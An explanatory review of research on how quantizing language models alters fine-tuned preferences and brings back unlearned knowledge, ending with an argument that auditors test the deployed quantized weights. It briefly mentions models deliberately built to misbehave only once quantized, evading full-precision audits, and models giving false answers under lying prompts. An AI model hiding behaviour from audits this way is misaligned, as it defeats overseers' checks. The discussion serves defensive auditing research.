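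The explicit students were more stable. Their relative net strength stayed between 0.98 and 1.19 under all the real quantizers at 8 and 4 bits, a range about five times narrower than the subliminal students'. With reversed and shuffled errors included, it was only about two and a half times narrower. The subliminal students trained for 342 steps instead of nine, so their weights changed more, and Masud and Shefa acknowledge that they can't tell whether the larger changes or the subliminal training itself made the difference. Comparing students whose weights had changed by the same amount would help separate the two explanations.

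### What stayed the same inside

Masud and Shefa measured how much of the fine-tuning remained in the weights. If d is the list of differences between a student's weights and the untrained model's, and d_Q is the same list after quantizing both models, the share that survives is

(d_Q · d)/(d · d).

This was 99.8% under 4-bit HQQ and 99.4% under NF4, although the two quantizers changed the answers in opposite directions.

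They also measured the direction that fine-tuning added by subtracting the untrained model's average activation from the student's at layer 14 of 28, just before the answer. Under 8-bit HQQ, this direction had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the 16-bit direction and kept its full strength. Under 4-bit HQQ, the similarity was roughly 0.9, and the direction kept over 93% of its strength.

They do not report this measurement for NF4, the quantizer that suppressed the preference. The evidence that the direction can survive when the preference weakens comes from tests with random noise scaled to the size of the HQQ errors. The direction survived the noise about as well as it survived 4-bit HQQ, but the panda probability fell by 1 to 2 points in one draw of the noise, 6 to 9 in another and 20 to 22 in the third.

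Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are still about 26 degrees apart, so the new direction's component perpendicular to the old one is nearly half as long as its component along it. Masud and Shefa also averaged over 200 prompts about numbers but measured the preference on questions about animals, where the direction may have changed more.

### How the answer can move while the direction stays

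A model chooses "panda" by giving it a higher score than other animals, and the layer-14 direction is only one influence on that score. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), show roughly how much the preference adds to the score. At 16 bits, the controls' 17% corresponds to log-odds of about −1.6 and the students' average of 54% to about 0.2, so the preference adds 1.7 (calculated from unrounded values). The same calculation gives 2.2 under 4-bit HQQ and 0.6 under NF4.

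The controls hardly changed, so the drop must involve something that fine-tuning put into the students, not just a uniform shift in every model's preference for pandas. Fine-tuning altered all 28 layers, so part of the preference may bypass the layer-14 direction. Suppose the direction contributes 1.0 of the 1.7 and changes in later layers contribute 0.7. If quantization reduces the first part to 0.95 and the second to −0.35, the total drops to 0.6, but a probe at layer 14 would show almost no change.

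Rounding may also change how the later layers respond to the same direction. Suppose a student's final activation is (3, 1), where the first number carries the preference, and a control's is (0, 1). The output layer scores "panda" against a rival animal with the weights (0.6, −1.6). The student's score is 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, or a probability of 55%, and the control's is −1.6, or 17%. If rounding lowers the first weight to 0.4 and leaves both activations unchanged, the student's score falls to −0.4, or 40%, while the control's stays at −1.6.

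Masud and Shefa observed this effect when they rounded only the output layer, to 3 bits. The students' panda probability fell to 41 and 42%, while the controls and the untrained model stayed near 17%. Fine-tuning had not changed the output layer, and all the layers before it were still in 16 bits, so every activation that a probe could read was unchanged. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a preserved direction does not guarantee preserved behaviour, though few people would deploy a model with only its output layer at 3 bits.

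### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Developers sometimes train a model to forget material such as private data or copyrighted books, which is called unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding the model to 4 bits can bring much of this material back. They think the old behaviour returned because rounding erased the weight change made by unlearning, whereas in the panda study most of the weight change seemed to survive even though the behaviour changed.

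In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the novels worse, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats them as answers to avoid. They combined each method with one of two safeguards for the model's other knowledge. One is a KL penalty that keeps its predictions on other text close to the original model's, and the other is ordinary training on that text. The scores below measure how closely the model's continuations match the novels, from 0 to 100.

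| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4-bit RTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent with other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO with other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Across the methods with safeguards, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% figure seems to be relative to the quantized original model, which had itself lost some of the knowledge. GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as RTN in tests on news articles.

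Quantization also undid most of the side effects of unlearning. On the news articles, gradient ascent with a KL penalty had lowered the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep, from 55.2 to 23.1. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised that score to 45.8, close to the 48.2 that the original model scored at 4 bits. Random damage would be unlikely to raise the score this much, so quantization had probably moved the model back towards the original.

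Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights, since unlearning methods use small learning rates to avoid harming the rest of the model. If the rounding step is 0.1 at 4 bits and unlearning lowers a weight from 0.34 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, with a step of about 0.0055, they round to 0.342 and 0.331, so the change survives.

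### Surviving on average

*QUAIL* (2026), a paper on quantization-aware unlearning, says that changing a weight by less than half a rounding step will often leave it at the same rounded value. Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed the rounding step to affect the quantized model, which is too strict, because a weight close to a rounding boundary can cross it after a tiny change.

Ten weights spread evenly from 0.255 to 0.345 all round to 0.3. If each increases by 0.01, nine still round to 0.3, but the largest becomes 0.355 and rounds to 0.4. The total change is 0.1 both before and after rounding, but after rounding it is all in one weight.

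By Masud and Shefa's formula, 100% of this change survives, even though rounding erased it in nine of the ten weights. The cosine similarity between the changes before and after rounding is only 0.32. If a token's input is 1 for all ten weights, the output changes by 0.1, as intended. If its input is 1 for the first nine and 0 for the tenth, the output should change by 0.09 but doesn't change at all. If its input is 0 for the first nine and 1 for the tenth, the output changes by 0.1 instead of 0.01.

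A fine-tuned behaviour that depends on many weights pushing the same way can therefore survive, while one that depends on a few particular weights may vanish or become exaggerated. This is probably why over 99% survival in the panda study is such a poor guide to the answers. The students' weight changes had a total length of about 5.7 across roughly 6.5 billion weights, or about 0.00007 for a typical weight. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the narrowest NF4 step in Llama-3.1-8B at 0.00084. If the steps in Qwen are similar, most individual changes either disappeared or became at least ten times larger.

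Rounding can erase even the average change if the original weights already lie on the quantizer's grid. In the example, if ten weights all start at 0.3 and rise to 0.31, rounding returns them to 0.3. This may have happened when Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DAQ*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to write in a particular conversational style and then rounded it to FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The style score fell from 1.709 to 1.081 out of 2, while general ability stayed about the same (1.438 before and 1.491 after). DeepSeek had released the original weights in FP8, so many of them were probably at or near values that the new rounding could restore.

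Yu and colleagues then chose the rounding scales to minimize the errors, as most quantizers aim to do. This lowered the style score to as little as 0.260, close to the 0.215 of the model before fine-tuning. Choosing scales that kept the sign of each weight's change raised it to as much as 1.761, slightly above the unquantized model. Stable results with 8-bit HQQ therefore don't show that every 8-bit format preserves fine-tuned behaviour.

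### Later work on unlearning

Later experiments suggest that small weight changes are only part of the explanation. Sadhu and colleagues found changes 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest NF4 step, but much less knowledge came back. Gradient ascent lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 76.3% to 26.0%, about the level of guessing. NF4 raised it only to 31.0%. If rounding had erased the unlearning, accuracy should have returned to somewhere near 76%. (This version of gradient ascent also ruined the model's general knowledge, so it is not a model that anyone would deploy.)

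In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) applied the same kinds of unlearning as Zhang and colleagues to Llama-2-7B, using the same two collections of text. In their results for standard fine-tuning, no memorization score rose by more than 1.4 points at 4 bits, and most fell, although they, like Zhang and colleagues, describe 4-bit rounding as reversing standard unlearning. These models mainly lost knowledge that they should have kept. Whether forgotten material returns evidently depends on details of the training.

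Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. They argue that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region of possible weights where it forgets, so even a small disturbance can push it out. If so, rounding errors can restore the knowledge even if the weight changes survive. Masud and Shefa's shuffles could help decide between the two explanations. Adding shuffled rounding errors to an unlearned 16-bit model disturbs it as much as quantization does but leaves the weight changes in place. If the knowledge still returns, the disturbance is enough to explain it.

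Most proposed fixes make the weight changes larger and confine them to fewer places. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. With gradient ascent and a KL penalty, this lowered the 4-bit score for reproducing the novels from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep, from 51.3 to 35.5. Abitante and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and merged these into the weights before rounding. In their best case, the score for reproducing the novels was 0.00 at 16 bits and 0.14 at 4 bits.

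*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) updates only selected layers, which raised the share of weight changes that were at least half a 4-bit step from under 1% to 5.6%. But memorization was also low with the older methods, and rose by less than one point from 8 to 4 bits. Sadhu and colleagues enlarged every change in the relevant layers to at least a full step. Accuracy on the biology questions then fell from 43.0% to 39.0% under NF4 instead of rising. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning so that the model learns to forget despite rounding errors.

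The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (June 2026) also did well at 4 bits. The unlearned model's score for reproducing forgotten news articles rose from 1.1 to 5.8 after quantization, still far below the 20.1 of a quantized model that had never trained on them. Its score for the novels stayed at 0.9. Rounding to 4 bits can therefore bring back forgotten knowledge with some unlearning methods, but this is avoidable.

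### Testing the weights that people use

Masud and Shefa conclude that auditors should test the exact quantized weights a company will deploy. Ferrara (2026) makes the same case to policymakers in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*. He adds that developers rarely repeat the safety evaluation after compressing a model.

The panda study alone is weak evidence for a general rule. It covers one model, one harmless preference and two training seeds, and measures only the first word of answers to 50 similar questions. The explicit students kept their preference under both quantizers, and most of what developers deliberately teach a model is closer to explicit training. Quantization also doesn't cause every gap between a model's internal state and its answers. The 16-bit models also gave false answers in the experiments with prompts that encourage lying, while probes could still detect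 the truth.

The recommendation still has other support. The unlearning results come from several models and concern safety measures that developers might rely on. Measurements of correctness agreement show that individual answers can change even when the overall score hardly does. People can also deliberately build models that misbehave only once quantized, and a 16-bit audit would miss that misbehaviour.

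Testing the deployed copy also takes less work than proving that 16-bit results carry over. An auditor can run the same behavioural tests on the quantized model, which needs less memory than the original. The tests should include a control quantized in the same way. Without one, an auditor could mistake a general change in the model's answers for a change in the trait. The fall from 17% to about 10% in two of the shuffles is an example of such a general change.

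This is harder for models with public weights, because users choose their own quantizers and the developer can't test every copy. Testing several common quantizers would help, but as the panda students show, the result for one would not put a limit on the results for others. A company that audits an NF4 copy and later switches to HQQ would therefore need to repeat the audit, even though both copies come from the same 16-bit weights.
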